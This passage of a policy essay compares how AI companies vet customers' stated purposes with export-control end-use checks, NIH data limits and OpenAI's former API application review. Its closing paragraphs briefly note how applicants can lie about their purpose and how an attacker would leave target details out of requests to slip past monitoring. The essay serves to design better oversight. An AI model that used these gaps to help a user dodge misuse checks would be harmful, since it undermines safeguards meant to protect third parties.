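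The wording resembles OpenAI's newer definition of cyber abuse, but it is clearer about who can give permission. Authorisation can come from the system's owner, operator or administrator, so a hosting company that runs a server for someone else could give it. Anthropic's policy refers mainly to the owner. How the rule applies also depends on what the exporter knew or should have known at the time. An exporter that made reasonable enquiries and was deceived is in a much better position than one that ignored an obvious warning.

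US officials sometimes visit buyers before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. In a 2004 audit, the US Government Accountability Office found serious weaknesses in the visits after shipment. Officials had completed them for only a small share of the licences granted for countries of concern. They often did not check whether the buyer was following the licence conditions, and many lacked the technical training to tell. Some buyers did not know the conditions, and China limited officials' access to the sites.

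These visits cannot show how often end-use statements are false overall. Officials tend to choose transactions that already look risky, so the failure rate should be higher than it would be among all buyers. A successful visit is also weak evidence if the inspector only confirms that a machine is in the right building, because the same machine could make car parts at one time and missile parts at another.

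An AI company has an important advantage over an exporter because its customers keep coming back to use the model. If the company keeps records, it can review a customer's work, and it can cut off access in seconds, while an exporter cannot recall a machine tool from another country. But an exporter's inspector can see the factory where the tool is used, while an AI company usually sees only prompts and answers. It may know exactly what exploit a customer asked for but not whose server the customer used it on.

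### OpenAI's early application review

OpenAI once judged purposes much more widely. In the first years of its API, before ChatGPT existed, developers needed OpenAI's approval to launch an application. The pre-launch form asked for the application's primary use and a description of no more than five lines. Developers had to say who the users would be and how they would limit misuse, for instance by filtering content or having a person check the output. They also had to confirm that they had read OpenAI's guidelines on acceptable uses.

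The most useful evidence was probably a video. Developers had to show each feature running, in no more than two minutes, with several different inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. A reviewer assessing a homework helper for schools, for example, could see how it responded to an obscene question, which would be more informative than a promise that the product was educational.

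OpenAI usually replied within two business days. It could approve the application, ask for more information or turn it down. A company can therefore ask detailed questions about purpose and still aim to answer quickly, at least while it has a manageable number of customers. OpenAI later replaced the detailed form with a simplified one.

OpenAI ended the whole process in late 2022. On 25 October, it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, as long as they followed its policies. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications at all. OpenAI said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

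That explains what replaced the review better than why OpenAI dropped it. Growth is a likely reason, since a person can watch videos from a few hundred developers but not from everyone who wants to add a language model to a website. The review may also have become less informative as developers began to change their products every week. An approval in March is little evidence about the version customers use in June, unless the developer submits every change.

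The early review was easier than a security review in one respect, because it usually covered a finished product that limited what end users could do with the model. A homework helper that refuses to discuss anything except schoolwork is hard to turn into a tool for fraud, even if its developer has doubtful motives. An approved penetration tester, however, writes the prompts and can change the task at any time. The early review is more comparable to Anthropic's current review of constrained products, in which customers cannot direct the model. For those products, a video of the product responding to a misuse attempt would still be good evidence.

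OpenAI's return to reviewing purposes also suggests that the 2022 decision was not a rejection of the method itself. Daybreak and the biology programmes cover far fewer customers than the API does, and a mistake could cause much more harm. It makes more sense to spend an hour on an applicant who wants to develop exploits than on one who wants to summarise restaurant reviews.

### Fixed lists, outside records and later inspection

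The four systems make purposes checkable in different ways.

| Review | What the purpose is compared with | What no stated purpose can unlock | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology access | The institution's mission and, after approval, the uses in its application | Help with biological weapons | OpenAI monitors for use that departs from the approved purpose |
| NIH genomic data | The limits participants agreed to | Attempts to identify participants | Researchers report on their progress |
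| US export controls | The buyer's business and known red flags | Unauthorised intrusion, under the cybersecurity exception | Officials visit some buyers |
| OpenAI's early API review | OpenAI's guidelines and a video of the product | Uses that the guidelines ruled out | Monitoring replaced the review in 2022 |

A fixed list of permitted uses mainly helps reviewers treat similar applicants alike. It explains why DUOS could match a committee's decisions so closely, and it could shorten the wait for a security team with a routine task. But it does almost nothing to stop a liar, who can simply choose a permitted use. Some of the uses listed in OpenAI's biology terms, such as "laboratory research support", are also so broad that they could describe almost any experiment.

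An outside record is better protection against lies, provided someone else created it for another reason. Participants signed their consent forms before they knew who would ask for the data. A hospital has patients, staff and publications whether or not it applies for GPT-Rosalind. In security, a bug bounty programme's published scope works similarly, because the bounty hunter cannot rewrite it to suit an application. A signed client contract is nearly as good if the reviewer can contact the client, although two dishonest companies could sign one together.

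Only later inspection, not a list or a record, can show what a user does after approval, and the audit of export visits shows how easily inspection becomes a formality. An inspector needs to know the agreed limits, have the skill to recognise a departure from them, and be able to see the relevant activity. AI companies are well placed to see what customers ask for, but they are less able to recognise a departure if the application only said "security research", or if the classifier that checks the customer's requests never receives the application.

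The easiest improvement for security programmes would be to connect the records they already have. A testing firm could register each new client's permission and list of approved systems when the job begins, much as NIH attaches consent limits to each dataset. Software could then flag work on any system outside the list, so nobody would have to review every test. The firm would have some extra paperwork, and clients might object to an AI company storing their names. The check would also help only when requests include the target's address or name, which a careful attacker would try to leave out.
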